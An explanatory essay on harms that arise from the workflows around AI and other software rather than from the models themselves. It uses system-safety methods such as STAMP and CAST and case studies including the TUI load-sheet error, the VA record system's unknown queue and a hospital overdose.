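# Harms that arise from the workflow around an AI rather than from the model

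## How can a process cause harm when every part of it works?

An AI model rarely acts alone. For example, it may give a patient a risk score, and then a nurse, a rule or another program acts on the score or fails to. A workflow is the sequence of steps, people, software and rules that turns an AI output into an action. A component is any part of the workflow that can be tested alone, such as the model, a screen, a written procedure or one person's task. Workflows sometimes injure people or lose large sums even though each component behaves acceptably, because the components fit together badly. A warning may reach nobody, or two teams may each assume that the other is doing the check. Aerospace engineers began studying such accidents in the 1950s, under the name of system safety, and much of the evidence still comes from ordinary automation without machine learning.

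*The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Treynor Sloss, 2024) describes one such case, an outage at Google, from inside the company. (SRE is site reliability engineering, Google's discipline for keeping its services running.) Google gives some of its internal services a quota of computing resources, and a program called the quota rightsizer reduces the quota if a service consistently uses less. In 2021, the rightsizer received a wrong usage figure for a critical service. It worked as designed and calculated a new quota far below the service's actual usage. A safeguard delayed the cut for several weeks so that someone could intervene if the number was wrong, but nobody was notified of the pending cut. The cut then took effect, and a significant outage followed.

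Google's account of an outage on 14 December 2020 is so similar that it may describe the same event, though nothing confirms this. In a statement quoted by SecurityWeek, Google said that its engineers had moved its User ID Service, which keeps the identifier for every account, to a new quota system that October. They left parts of the old system in place, which reported the service's usage as zero. This had no effect until a grace period expired. Google had checks against unintended quota changes, but none covered a reported load of zero. IT World Canada reports that the disruption lasted 47 minutes.

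### The vocabulary of control

The quota case is a convenient introduction to STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats accidents as the result of inadequate control. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, introduced STAMP in a paper (Leveson, 2004) and described it in full in her book *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011).

A loss is an outcome that the people concerned will not accept, in this case the outage. A hazard is a state of the whole system that leads to a loss if conditions are bad enough. Google was in a hazard for weeks because a pending quota cut would bring the service down and nobody knew. Thinking about hazards is useful in practice because people have time to get out of one before the loss occurs.

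A controller is a person, organisation or program that issues actions to keep a process within limits. Feedback is the information it receives about the state of the process, and its process model is its picture of that state. The term is unrelated to AI models. A thermostat's process model is little more than the current temperature and the target. When a controller's process model is wrong or out of date, it may issue an unsafe control action, which is one that creates a hazard in the circumstances, such as cutting a quota below what a service needs.

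Leveson takes four conditions from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby: any controller must have a goal, a means of acting, a model of the process, and a way of observing it. The outage had two controllers, counting the engineers who might have stopped the cut, and they differed in which conditions they met.

| Condition | The quota rightsizer | The engineers who might have intervened |
|---|---|---|
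| Goal | Match each quota to actual use | Keep the service running |
| Means of acting | Reduce the quota | Stop the cut during the delay |
| Observation | A usage figure that was far too low | No message about the pending cut |
| Model | The service needs little | The quota is staying as it is |

The delay gave people weeks to act but no reason to do so. Falzone and Treynor Sloss report that Google had given a lot of attention to the algorithm that adjusts quotas but understood the feedback path less well. They have since found the same pattern in other Google systems.

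The usage figure was wrong, so something arguably did break in that example. The 1999 loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander is a clearer case, because the landing legs and the onboard software both met their specifications. According to Leveson, the legs produced spurious signals when they unfolded during the descent, as engineers expected. The software treated the signals as a sign of touchdown, as its requirements specified, and shut down the descent engines while the craft was still in the air. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, draws this as a single loop in which false feedback produces a process model that has the craft on the ground, which leads to a command that would have been correct on the ground.

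Many other accidents do come from a faulty component. Google had another quota-related outage in June 2025. Willison's *Google Cloud outage incident report* reproduces the company's report, in which Google blamed new code that lacked proper error handling and never ran during the rollout. The obvious remedy was to test that code better.

### From chains of failures to interactions

The older way to explain an accident is as a chain of events in which one failure leads to the next. Preventing accidents then means breaking the chain, usually by making some part more reliable or adding a backup. Leveson grants that this works well for physical breakdowns and relatively simple systems. It works less well when no part has failed, and the choice of where the chain begins is arbitrary. Falzone and Treynor Sloss ask whether a familiar type of outage started when the servers went offline, when someone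 changed a limit, when a programmer introduced the bug, or when the company first automated the maintenance job.

The sociologist Charles Perrow made the best-known argument against this view after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that accidents are inevitable in technologies that combine two properties. One is interactive complexity, meaning that parts can affect one another in ways nobody planned or can quickly understand. The other is tight coupling, meaning that a change in one part spreads to others before anyone can respond. Perrow concluded that people should not build such a system if an accident of this kind would be catastrophic.

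Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, accept Perrow's two properties but reject his conclusion that accidents are inevitable. They say he considers only one engineering remedy, redundancy, though they agree that redundancy adds complexity. At the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. But designers can also remove a hazard, loosen the coupling or fit an interlock, and these measures often make a system simpler. They argue that air traffic control is safe largely because its designers divided the sky into sectors and kept aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct mistakes.

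Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, argued that an organisation under pressure to save money can drift towards the edge of safe practice over time, as people in different departments each make sensible adjustments to their own work. His example was the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sailed with its bow doors open and capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing 193 people. The officer who should have watched the doors close had gone back to the wheelhouse to keep the ship on schedule, as was common practice. The captain could not see the doors from there and had no indicator light. The crew had also lowered the bow with ballast, because the ramp at Zeebrugge did not suit the ship, and the car deck had no dividers to hold back the water. Leveson writes that the people who made decisions about ship design, harbour design and scheduling each operated "reliably" on the information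 they had. That seems right about them, but the crew member responsible for closing the doors was asleep in his cabin, so this accident, like most, also involved a part that failed.

Leveson concludes from this history that reliability and safety are different properties. Reliability is the probability that a component meets its specified requirements over a given time and under given conditions. Safety is the absence of unacceptable losses, and it is a property of the whole system. A gun that fires dependably is as reliable in a crowded shopping mall as in an empty desert, but it is less safe there. Operators have even averted accidents by acting unreliably, breaking procedures that turned out to be dangerous in the circumstances.

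Leveson cites some harder evidence for software, a study by Robyn Lutz of 387 software errors that testers found in two spacecraft, Voyager and Galileo. The potentially dangerous errors came mostly from requirements that did not match what the spacecraft needed and from misunderstandings about how the software interacted with the rest of the system, not from programmers implementing the documented requirements incorrectly. Two spacecraft of that era are a narrow sample, but the finding is consistent with the Mars loss.

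### What a model's score leaves out

The argument about reliability also applies to AI models, which developers usually judge by scores. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) takes its title from one of the most common scores, the area under the curve. For a model that sorts cases into two classes, the AUC is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. The AUC doesn't depend on where a hospital sets its alarm threshold, who receives the alarm, or how many alarms the same nurse has had in the past hour. The same model could therefore have the same AUC at two hospitals with identical patients but be safe to use at only one.

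Kroll and colleagues extend the point to benchmarks for fairness, robustness and alignment, all of which a tester can observe in the component alone. A system is safe if the whole avoids a defined set of losses in every state of the system and its surroundings that the analysts have foreseen. A component's score contains no information about how people and programs interact, so no score can establish that the system is safe. The same limit applies to scores for a filter added to a model, and for a large general-purpose model that looks like one component only because it has taken over the work of many.

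The evidence is a collection of disasters. Because the cases were chosen for having gone wrong, they do not show how often good components add up to a bad system. But a few counterexamples are enough to show that good components do not guarantee a good system.

Kroll and colleagues call good component properties necessary but insufficient, while Leveson holds that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. Leveson's view seems stronger, because a fail-safe design can tolerate a poor component, and Kroll and colleagues cite research on organisations that stay safe with unreliable equipment by managing its limits. Testing the component is still necessary, if only to learn which failures the rest of the workflow has to contain.

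In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe (2022) argues that engineers should expect AI models to fail and should scrutinise the measures that take over when they do. The analysis therefore has to include where the data come from and the setting in which people use the output. Dobbe applies Ashby's conditions to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud, partly with the help of a risk-classification system. Many families went deep into debt and lost their homes. The system shaped decisions (action) using illegitimate inputs (observation). It contained no representation of what a false accusation would do to a family (model), and its objectives included no safeguard against one (goal). The algorithms also discriminated by ethnicity and income, so the model was partly at fault, but measuring its accuracy would not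 have revealed the missing safeguard.

### A test for a workflow harm

Applying these ideas to AI runs into a difficulty straight away. In Leveson's terms a component fails when it does not meet a requirement. Nobody writes a complete specification for a trained model. Developers fit it to examples, and it arrives with an error rate, which is one reason why Kroll and colleagues leave open whether STAMP will need changes before it suits AI. Suppose a hospital accepts a model knowing that it misses one case in twenty. On the day it misses one, has it failed? It has done what the hospital accepted. Two other questions are more useful:

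- Would the same model errors have been harmless in another workflow built for the same job?
- Would a plausibly better model have prevented the harm?

A harm comes from the workflow if a different workflow would have kept the model's errors from causing it and a better model would not have prevented it. If the reverse is true, the model is at fault. The better model in this comparison should be one that the organisation could have bought or trained at the time, because a model that never erred would prevent every harm that begins with an error.

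As Dobbe describes it, predictive policing causes harm through its workflow. A police force uses a machine-learning model to predict crime, and the model's developers adjust it until some measured bias disappears. Officers still have discretion and make more arrests in neighbourhoods they already over-police, and those arrests become training data for the next model. An improved model put into this loop degrades in the same way. The force could use the existing model with much less harm if it limited how officers used the predictions and did not retrain on its own arrests. This conclusion is inferred from the mechanism and supported by research on police data, but Dobbe does not measure the effect in a particular force.

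For a model fault, Kroll and colleagues supply a well-known case. A health-care model chose which high-risk patients should get extra care, and it used the cost of past treatment as a stand-in for how ill each patient was. Black patients in the United States spend far less on care for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. Any workflow that handed out care by that score would have inherited the error, and a model with a better measure of illness as its target would have removed it. (As a forecast of spending the same score might have been unobjectionable. That is why the comparison has to be with workflows built for the same job.)

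The death of a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 involved failures in both the AI and the workflow around it. An Uber test vehicle's automated driving system failed to recognise the person crossing the road, and the safety driver, who was supposed to take over, was looking at a phone. Better recognition would have prevented the death, and a workflow that kept the driver attentive quite possibly would have too. The US National Transportation Safety Board, as Dobbe quotes it, named the driver's inattention as the probable cause and said Uber contributed through inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of its drivers, and a lack of adequate means to deal with the complacency that automation causes.

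Occasionally neither repair helps, because the problem is the system's purpose. Kroll and colleagues point out, for example, that more accurate classification can perfect a system of surveillance.

### Two objections

A critic might say, with some justification, that the health-care case is typical, that most AI harms are plain model faults, and that talk of workflows distracts from fixing them. Kroll and colleagues' examples include facial-recognition programs that performed far worse on women of colour, and redesigning people's duties would not be the natural first response to that. No source here counts AI harms by type, so the workflow explanation should not be the default.

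Even when a model is at fault, the best repair may be to change how it is used. In May 2016 a Tesla on "Autopilot" drove into a truck that was crossing a Florida highway, killing the car's driver. The safety board found that the system "was not designed to, and could not, identify the truck". It also found that the design let drivers disengage for long periods. Dobbe sees two possible remedies: make the system able to detect crossing trucks, or restrict it to situations where failing to detect them cannot create a hazard. If the better model is years away, only the restriction is available now.

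The other complaint is that "the system did it" can explain anything and excuse everyone. After any accident, an investigator can find a message that did not arrive or a manager in a hurry, and call it inadequate control. STAMP is somewhat open to this complaint because Leveson declines to rank causes by importance. People also tend to give explanations that suit them. Studies that Leveson reviews found that people low in a hierarchy were more likely to blame the organisation for accidents, while those near the top blamed the workers. Investigators can avoid empty explanations by being specific. The account of the quota outage identifies one missing message rather than "poor communication", so an engineer can check whether the message existed and whether its recipient could have stopped the cut.

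Leveson calls blame the enemy of safety because investigators who want a culprit tend to stop once they have one, and witnesses who fear punishment talk less. This reasoning is narrower than excusing everyone, though the maxim sounds as if it does that. Dobbe replies to that objection that system safety has improved how organisations structure individual responsibility, citing aviation and health care, but the reply is short and relies on other people's research. Kroll and colleagues write more concretely that organisations with good safety records spread safety duties widely but assign accountability for decisions clearly.

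They also worry about the opposite injustice, blaming whoever was closest to the harm. Prosecutors charged the Uber safety driver with negligent homicide. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls a person in that position a "moral crumple zone", someone held responsible for a system they had little control over. Looking at the whole workflow doesn't have to excuse the driver, but it also draws attention to other people's decisions. Someone at Uber decided how to supervise its drivers, and someone at Google designed or approved a delay of several weeks without a notice.

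## How is an accident of this kind investigated?

CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) is the STAMP method for finding out why people made decisions like those. An investigator uses it after an accident, and starts by assuming that most people meant well and acted sensibly on what they knew. The work is then to find out what was wrong with their information, their tools or the way they shared out the job. Walsh and Schulker (2025), in *Applications of CAST to Understand and Mitigate Risks in AI Systems*, set out five steps:

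1. Assemble the basic information: the loss, the hazard and the events that led up to it.
2. Model the control structure, a diagram of the controllers, their actions and the feedback between them.
3. Analyse each controller's part in the loss, including what it knew and why its action seemed reasonable.
4. Identify flaws in the control structure as a whole, such as poor coordination, missing feedback or changes that nobody reviewed.
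5. Create a programme of improvements.

A TUI flight from Birmingham to Majorca on 21 July 2020 is a good practice case because the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB, 2021) published a detailed account of it. The software involved was an ordinary reservation system, not AI. A programming flaw in it produced a wrong weight for the aircraft, which the pilots used. Nobody was hurt, and the AAIB concluded that the error did not compromise the safety of the flight. Its investigators did not use CAST, but they recorded enough facts to apply most of it.

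### Assembling the facts

The loss to prevent is a crash, and the hazard is an airliner taking off with thrust and speeds that its pilots calculated for the wrong weight.

Airlines generally do not weigh their passengers, so TUI used standard weights of 69 kg for a woman and 35 kg for a child. Its reservation system added these up to produce a load sheet, which the pilots used to calculate their take-off. TUI had stopped flying for several months because of Covid-19, and by the time of this flight it had an upgraded version of the system. The programmers worked in a country where "Miss" is used for a girl and "Ms" for a woman, so the new software could give a woman who used "Miss" the weight of a child.

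The error came to light on 10 July. A flight dispatcher and a TUI systems manager noticed a woman listed as a child, and a check of the same flight turned up two more. Staff began to change "Miss" to "Ms" by hand in the bookings for upcoming flights, and on 17 July the programmers added software to do it automatically. On 21 July three TUI aircraft nevertheless left the UK with wrong load sheets. The first was the Birmingham flight, with 187 passengers. The system had counted 38 women as children, and the load sheet was 1,244 kg too low. (Thirty-eight errors of 34 kg would come to 1,292 kg, a difference that the AAIB does not explain.)

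When a load sheet understates a plane's weight, pilots use too little thrust. These pilots used a thrust setting of 88.3%. At the true weight, the rules required 88.2% in calm air, so they had just enough. The air was calm, but they had cautiously assumed a five-knot tailwind, which calls for extra thrust. No check on the weight contributed to the margin. With that tailwind, they would have needed 88.9%.

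At this stage the investigator has to avoid passing judgment. Leveson warns against writing "could have" and "should have", because a better decision is always easy to see afterwards, and pointing it out does not explain the one that people made. In *Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory (CAST) of an Adverse Event*, Harrington, Thomas and colleagues (2024) wrote questions next to the events in their timeline of a hospital case and treated the timeline only as a starting point. For the TUI flight, an investigator would want to know why nobody filed a safety report on 10 July, why the corrections did not reach these bookings, and why the pilots accepted a load sheet with 65 children when the flight plan had 29.

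### What each controller knew

The pilots are only two of the controllers in the diagram. The programmers controlled how the software assigned weights. TUI's systems staff could correct a booking, check-in staff could compare each passenger with the record, and the dispatcher could query a load sheet. Managers decided who did these jobs and when. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* teaches investigators to record each controller's safety responsibilities, its unsafe control actions, the flaws in its process model, and the context in which it acted.

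The people who accepted the upgrade had good evidence that it worked. TUI's staff had helped look for risks in advance, and the system behaved as expected in user acceptance testing, in which a customer's own staff try out software before agreeing to use it. Training meetings in London in February 2020 had covered titles such as Mr, Mrs and Dr. But nobody discussed the connection between a title and a weight, and none of the test scenarios covered titles. The British staff surely knew that grown women call themselves "Miss", and the programmers knew how their software treated the word, but the tests could have revealed the mismatch only if somebody had thought to check for it.

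The best chance to treat the error as a hazard came on 10 July, when the dispatcher caught it. No one filed a safety report or a ground operations report, and the AAIB doesn't say why. A likely reason is that staff quickly found a correction that worked, so the matter looked closed. A report might have led someone to ask who would make the corrections on a Saturday.

Those corrections depended on one team, and later two, who went through the next day's flights every afternoon and evening and checked again in the morning where possible. The teams did not work at weekends. TUI also asked check-in staff to make sure that women were not listed as children, but this was only a recommendation and was not in the operations manual.

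The automatic correction could change a booking only before the passenger checked in, and online check-in opened 24 hours before departure. Passengers on the early Tuesday flight could therefore check in early on Monday, presumably before the teams were back at work.

Even this explanation is incomplete. The automatic correction had been in place since Friday, so it should have changed many of the titles before anyone checked in. The AAIB suggests that it may not have been working because a programmer was modifying it on the Monday, but does not explain why the usual check on Monday afternoon missed the errors. A CAST investigator would interview the programmer and the two teams, whereas the AAIB relied on a form from the pilot and information from the airline.

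The pilots noticed that the load sheet gave a take-off weight 1,606 kg below the flight plan's. They attributed the difference to the different mix of passengers. The commander thought that 65 children was a high number but a plausible one, because passengers had cancelled and changed trips at short notice in the run-up to the grounding. Differences between planned and actual weights were also common. The figures for baggage and taxi fuel looked unusual too, and the pilots considered both before they accepted the load sheet.

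In a sense they were right, because thirty-six extra children account for about 1,224 kg of the difference. The weight and the number of children matched because both came from the same mistake, so comparing them could not reveal it. TUI's rules required a new load sheet after a last-minute change of more than 500 kg, but the rule did not help while everyone believed the figure.

### Coordination, change and recommendations

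The fourth step is to examine how the controllers worked together. TUI had people correcting titles on weekdays, software correcting them before check-in, and airport staff who might notice any that were missed. Nobody in the AAIB's account was responsible for making sure these measures overlapped.

A worse case of poor coordination, which also did not involve AI, was the crash of Comair Flight 5191 at Lexington, Kentucky, in 2006. Nothing was wrong with the aircraft, but the pilots took off from the wrong runway, which was too short. Construction work had changed the route to the right runway, and their chart did not show the change. Paul Nelson, a Comair pilot, wrote a CAST analysis of the crash that MIT OpenCourseWare uses as a worked example. According to his analysis, the airport had faxed a notice to the airline, but the airline's procedures left it out of the pilots' paperwork. Comair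 relied on the airport's recorded broadcast to include such notices, but the air traffic controllers responsible for the broadcast had left some of them out.

Investigators also look for changes that made an old assumption false. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) describes the 2014 explosion of a reactor at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. Operators were warming the reactor with a liquid that everyone believed could not react with the catalyst inside. Tests had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition changed over the years and nobody repeated them. When the reaction started, a protective device closed the exhaust line to keep liquid out, as designed, but this also trapped the gas. At TUI the changes came within a few weeks: new software, a return to flying after a long break, and a correction that moved partly from people to a program.

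The last step is to recommend improvements. The table sets TUI's measures beside some that a CAST investigator might add.

| Flaw | What followed at TUI | Possible addition |
|---|---|---|
| The software gave women a child's weight | An upgrade of the system that produces load sheets | Tests of titles against weights for each country where the airline sells tickets |
| Corrections lapsed over a weekend | A daily manual check and, from 24 July, a formal procedure | A schedule that follows check-in times and not office hours |
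| The weight and the number of children came from the same mistake | A second check against booked passenger numbers | An alert to the dispatcher when the number of children is far above the plan |
| The first catch produced no report | No specific measure in the AAIB's list | A report for every load-sheet error, including those that staff correct in time |

### What a single root cause leaves out

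The AAIB named one cause, a flaw in the IT system. That is correct, because the load sheets would have been right without the flaw. A workflow that kept up the corrections over the weekend would also have prevented the incident, so this is a mixed case like the Tempe crash and not purely a workflow failure. An investigator who stopped at the flaw would recommend only correcting the software. But TUI knew about the flaw for eleven days and still sent out three aircraft with wrong load sheets, and another software error could get through in the same way.

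MIT OpenCourseWare calls stopping an investigation early "root cause seduction". Settling on a single cause gives people an illusion of control, and they then fix one symptom after another without changing the process that produces them.

*Applying CAST to a Healthcare Adverse Event* (Thomas, Harrington and Leveson, 2026) compares the findings of two investigations into a missed test result at a US hospital, another case without AI. The hospital had used standard root cause analysis, and researchers at MIT then applied CAST to the same event. A patient with breast cancer had blood tests before surgery, and her level of the hormone cortisol was 0.5. The normal range is 5 to 25 for a morning sample and 3 to 12 for an afternoon one. The clinician who ran the tests missed the result, and so did the other clinicians involved at the hospital. A cardiologist elsewhere spotted it ten days later,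 and the patient recovered. The hospital concluded that the first clinician had rushed and lacked expertise, and it reminded staff to read results carefully.

The MIT team asked why missing the result had made sense. The usual results screen showed abnormal values in red and normal ones in black. The laboratory had not set up a flag for cortisol because its range depends on the time of day, so even a dangerously low value appeared in black. Black therefore meant either that a value was normal or that the computer had not checked it. The researchers asked people at several levels how many common tests had no working flag. Most had no idea, and one answered that 99.9% of flags were on. A script then found that flags were effectively disabled for 15% of common tests, a problem nobody had the job of looking for.

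The hospital's own investigation had led to one technical repair, flagging cortisol against the morning range at all hours. Under that rule, an afternoon result of 15 looks normal but is too high, and one of 4 looks abnormal but is fine. Thomas and colleagues recommended separate morning and afternoon orders, which other institutions already used, and a third colour to distinguish "not checked" from "normal".

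CAST did better in this comparison, but its inventor and her colleagues ran the analysis themselves, on a case they had selected, and they already had the first investigation's findings. They spent about 20 hours on interviews and 10 on analysis but do not report how long the hospital spent, so some of the improvement may come from extra effort rather than the method. The surgeon and the oncologist were unavailable for interview, so the explanation of their part is conjecture.

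An investigator can also use CAST when the AI model itself is flawed. Walsh and Schulker applied it to the health-care model that used the cost of past treatment as a stand-in for illness. The care programme automatically enrolled patients with scores above the 97th percentile and referred those above the 55th to doctors for evaluation. In their analysis, the doctors' review was a weak safeguard because the doctors trusted the model and had a similar bias. The administrators who approved the model, the engineers who built it and the doctors all lacked feedback on how it performed in use. Walsh and Schulker recommended publishing the results of the model's decisions, trying different divisions of work between the model and the doctors, and choosing a better target for the model, such as the number of chronic conditions.

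### AcciMap and FRAM

*What do applications of system thinking analysis methods tell us* (2019) lists CAST among four systems methods that safety researchers have used widely since about 2000. Two of the others, AcciMap and FRAM, suit somewhat different questions.

Jens Rasmussen, who also described how organisations drift towards the edge of safe practice, developed AcciMap. The investigator puts every contributing decision and event on one page, arranged by level, and draws arrows from causes to effects. Read's *Why do work systems fail* lists the levels as governments; regulators and industry bodies; companies; supervisors; workers; and equipment and surroundings. On an AcciMap of the TUI flight, the top two levels would be nearly empty because the AAIB does not discuss regulation, and the gap might prompt someone to ask about regulation. The arrows do not record what each person believed,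 so an investigator who wants that has to add it.

FRAM (Functional Resonance Analysis Method) comes from the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel and begins with how the work normally goes. The investigator lists the activities involved and describes each by its input, output, preconditions, resources, timing and controls, then works out how ordinary variations in several activities could combine to cause harm. The method fits the TUI weekend rather well, because it is normal for check-in to open a day ahead, for office teams to take weekends off and for programmers to improve their code. Hollnagel's broader theory, Safety-II, emphasizes learning from what goes right, which Leveson (2020) argues against in *Safety III*. Any of these methods would probably yield similar recommendations in the TUI case, provided that the investigator could interview the people involved.

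### What incident records can show

A single investigation can explain one accident but cannot show how common that kind of accident is. To find out, researchers use collections such as the AI Incident Database, a public record of harms and near misses that relies mostly on news stories. Walsh and Schulker sorted 100 of its cases into 7 kinds of loss and 14 hazards. Injury and property damage were the most common losses, often because a vehicle did not keep enough distance. In other cases, people lost their freedom, income or benefits after a decision that relied on an AI. None of the losses or hazards was unique to AI, which is some reason to think that methods from older industries will work for AI too.

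*The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent attempt to find causes in the database. It attributes about 83% of workplace incidents to "misaligned" AI, meaning AI that did a task differently from the way workers would have preferred.

The researchers began with all 1,256 incidents in the database up to November 2025. GPT-5, a language model, read the descriptions and classified 286 as having happened at work. It also matched 214 of the incidents to at least one task on a list of 171 computer-based tasks, such as gathering legal research. Separately, 202 workers rated how an AI should behave in these tasks, on 12 pairs of opposite traits such as "practical" and "imaginative".

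For each trait in each incident, GPT-5 then answered whether the AI showed the trait when the worker needed the opposite, and whether the incident would still have occurred without the trait. The researchers counted the trait as a cause if GPT-5 answered yes to the first question and no to the second, and the surveyed workers had preferred the opposite trait. One such trait in one task was enough to count the whole incident, and 179 of the 214 incidents (83.6%) met this test.

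The 83% is not a share of all AI incidents, and it does not separate model faults from workflow faults. In 59% of the mismatched tasks, the AI was "basic" when workers wanted it "precise", by far the most common mismatch. The instructions to GPT-5 defined "basic" as fast and simple "even if less perfect", which fits almost any wrong output. In one of the legal cases, a South African team used an AI tool that invented case law for an urgent court filing. The researchers treat this as an AI that was too imaginative. A more accurate tool would have kept the invented cases out of the filing, but so would a colleague who looked them up, and GPT-5 was not asked about colleagues. De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues acknowledge that their definition does not rule out causes outside their list of traits. The 83% therefore does not show whether most of these harms, or very few, came from the workflow.

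The researchers also attribute about 74% of the mismatched tasks to developers. They base this on the preferences of 197 developers recruited online, not on evidence about the people who built the systems in the incidents. The figure shows that developers and workers often want different things from an AI, but it does not establish who was responsible for a particular incident.

It is also unclear how far to trust a language model's judgment about causes. Two researchers reviewed GPT-5's answers on 100 incidents, and agreement was high, with a kappa of 0.90 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). But they could see its answers when deciding whether they agreed, which tends to raise agreement. They also relied on the same news stories. A reporter who writes about an invented citation may not know who was supposed to check it or how many other filings were due that day.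 Neither a person nor a language model can recover those details from a story that leaves them out.

De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues note that the database mostly contains newsworthy harms in the United States and may miss workers' everyday experience. Errors caught in time are probably the rarest entries. When the TUI dispatcher caught the error on 10 July, no report followed even inside the airline, and no newspaper had reason to cover it. With so few catches on record, nobody can calculate from the database how often a check works.

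## What has gone wrong in hospitals?

Hospitals can often recover details that a news story leaves out, because their electronic records show who ordered what and when. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for veterans, had to do this after thousands of orders for care went missing in a new record system. The system was ordinary software without machine learning. The fullest account is *The New Electronic Health Record’s Unknown Queue* (2022), by the department's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General (VA OIG).

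### Orders that nobody received

In October 2020 the Mann-Grandstaff VA Medical Center in Spokane, Washington, became the first VA hospital to switch to a record system made by Cerner, now owned by Oracle. To order an X-ray or a follow-up appointment, a clinician had to choose a location from a drop-down list. The list offered every location in the hospital, including some that the software did not match to that kind of order. If the clinician picked one of those, the software treated the order as successful but sent it to a list called the unknown queue instead of to the clinic that should have acted on it. Hospital staff could not see the queue and did not know it existed.

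Clinicians lost control of an order once the software accepted it. The doctor believed an appointment was coming, the clinic had never heard of the patient, and neither had any reason to check. Patients noticed first, when they asked about scans that nobody had scheduled. A radiology technician reported the problem four days after the launch, and the next day Cerner's service desk found more than 2,000 lost orders. By June 2021 the total had passed 11,000.

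VA clinicians then reviewed 1,286 of the orders and identified 149 cases of harm. They classed 2 as major, 52 as moderate and 95 as minor. One of the major cases involved a homeless patient with depression who had recently screened positive for suicide risk. A psychiatrist ordered a follow-up visit in four weeks, the order went to the queue, and nobody scheduled the visit. Six weeks after the first appointment, the patient called a crisis line from a park, with a razor and a plan to use it, and was admitted to hospital.

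Even the minor cases could involve long delays. A patient with uncontrolled diabetes waited 14 months for an appointment about treatment. By that time a doctor had diagnosed kidney disease caused by the diabetes, which was still uncontrolled. The inspectors do not say that the delay caused either problem.

The 149 is the VA's own count, from a review of about an eighth of the orders, and the inspectors did not verify it. The 11,000 is a count of orders, not of patients who missed care. About 77% of the orders were for radiology, and radiology staff with a particular level of access could find unprocessed ones in a "virtual room". The VA's deputy secretary argued that the radiology orders did not belong in the total, but the inspectors kept them in because staff had to sort out each one.

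The parties disagreed about whether anything had broken. In their draft, the inspectors called the queue a "dysfunction". VA programme leaders and Oracle objected that it was a function of the system, and in the final version the inspectors call it an "element" that works as intended but caused harm through its design and operation. The queue is meant to catch orders that the software cannot deliver, which is a sensible safeguard as long as somebody is watching it.

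The deputy secretary also wrote that orders mostly go unfulfilled because of human error, such as mistakes in data entry. Clinicians did choose the wrong locations, but the VA's older record system warned a clinician when an order was invalid and would not let anyone sign it. The same mistake was therefore harmless in another workflow for the same job, so this is a much clearer workflow failure than the TUI flight.

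Cerner's customers had been discussing the queue on a help forum since at least 2014, yet the inspectors found no evidence that the company gave the VA usable information about it before the launch. Cerner later produced a document stating that a VA leader had approved the queue in January 2020. That leader and the leader's supervisor told the inspectors they had not known about the queue.

The repairs took a long time. Cerner removed the unmatched locations in September 2021 and added a warning for clinicians in February 2022. Until March 2022, hospital staff could not list the orders in the queue themselves and relied on a daily report from a Cerner employee. They had to cancel and re-enter each of those orders, and monitoring the queue took staff at the Spokane hospital an estimated 165 hours over six months.

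Even then, managers understood the queue poorly. On 23 June 2022 the head of the VA's record programme told the inspectors that the work was complete and that the queue held 28 orders on average. The inspectors had checked it that morning and found 522 orders across six medical centres. VA OIG (2024) listed the harm from the queue among its earlier findings on the record system, along with inadequate training and problems with medication orders.

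### Thirty-nine pills

In 2013, a boy at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) received 39 antibiotic pills at once when the correct dose was one. At the VA, a correct order had failed to arrive, but in this case the order was wrong and passed every check. UCSF's *Robert Wachter Examines Highs and Lows of Digitizing Health Care* (2015) is an interview with a senior UCSF doctor who wrote a book about the error. This case also involved ordinary software.

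A doctor meant to order a single 160 mg pill. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine* (2015), a simple input error turned this into 38.5 pills. The software would produce that number if it read the entry as 160 mg per kilogram for a patient who weighed 38.5 kg. The system issued alerts, but the doctor and the pharmacist both disregarded them. Clinicians there often overrode alerts because there were so many and the software did not distinguish serious errors from trivial ones.

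A robot then packed the pills. KevinMD's *The downsides of automating health care* (2015) suggests that twenty years earlier, a pharmacist counting out 38½ pills by hand would probably have questioned the order. Automation had removed a safety check that nobody had recognized, because the pharmacist's job at that point was only to count.

Brooke Levitt, a nurse who had worked at the hospital for ten months, was the last person who could have stopped the dose. The World's *When technology goes wrong in your doctor's office* (2016) reports that the dose seemed like a lot to her. She thought of asking the head nurse, who was busy, but decided against it. She scanned the barcode on the first pill, and the computer confirmed that the dose was 39 pills. Hours after taking them, the boy had a major seizure and stopped breathing, but he survived.

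The barcode scan worked correctly, because its purpose is to check that the nurse is giving what the doctor ordered. It could not show that the order was wrong, just as the number of children on TUI's load sheet could not show that a weight was wrong. The doctor and the pharmacist were the last people whose job included comparing the dose with what a patient should receive, so control was lost when they dismissed the alerts. Levitt's doubt was independent evidence, but Levitt gave more weight to the computer's confirmation. Psychologists call this tendency automation bias.

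A prominent warning that the dose was 38 times too high might have prevented the overdose without any other change to the software, though this is not certain. CRICO's *10 fold Dose Error Transferred with Patient Death Results* (2011) describes a patient who arrived at a rehabilitation facility with a tenfold error in her dose of digoxin, a heart drug. Her list of home medicines had given the dose as 0.0625 without a unit, and nobody had checked it. The admitting doctor correctly converted the wrong dose from milligrams to micrograms and ordered 625 micrograms instead of about 62.

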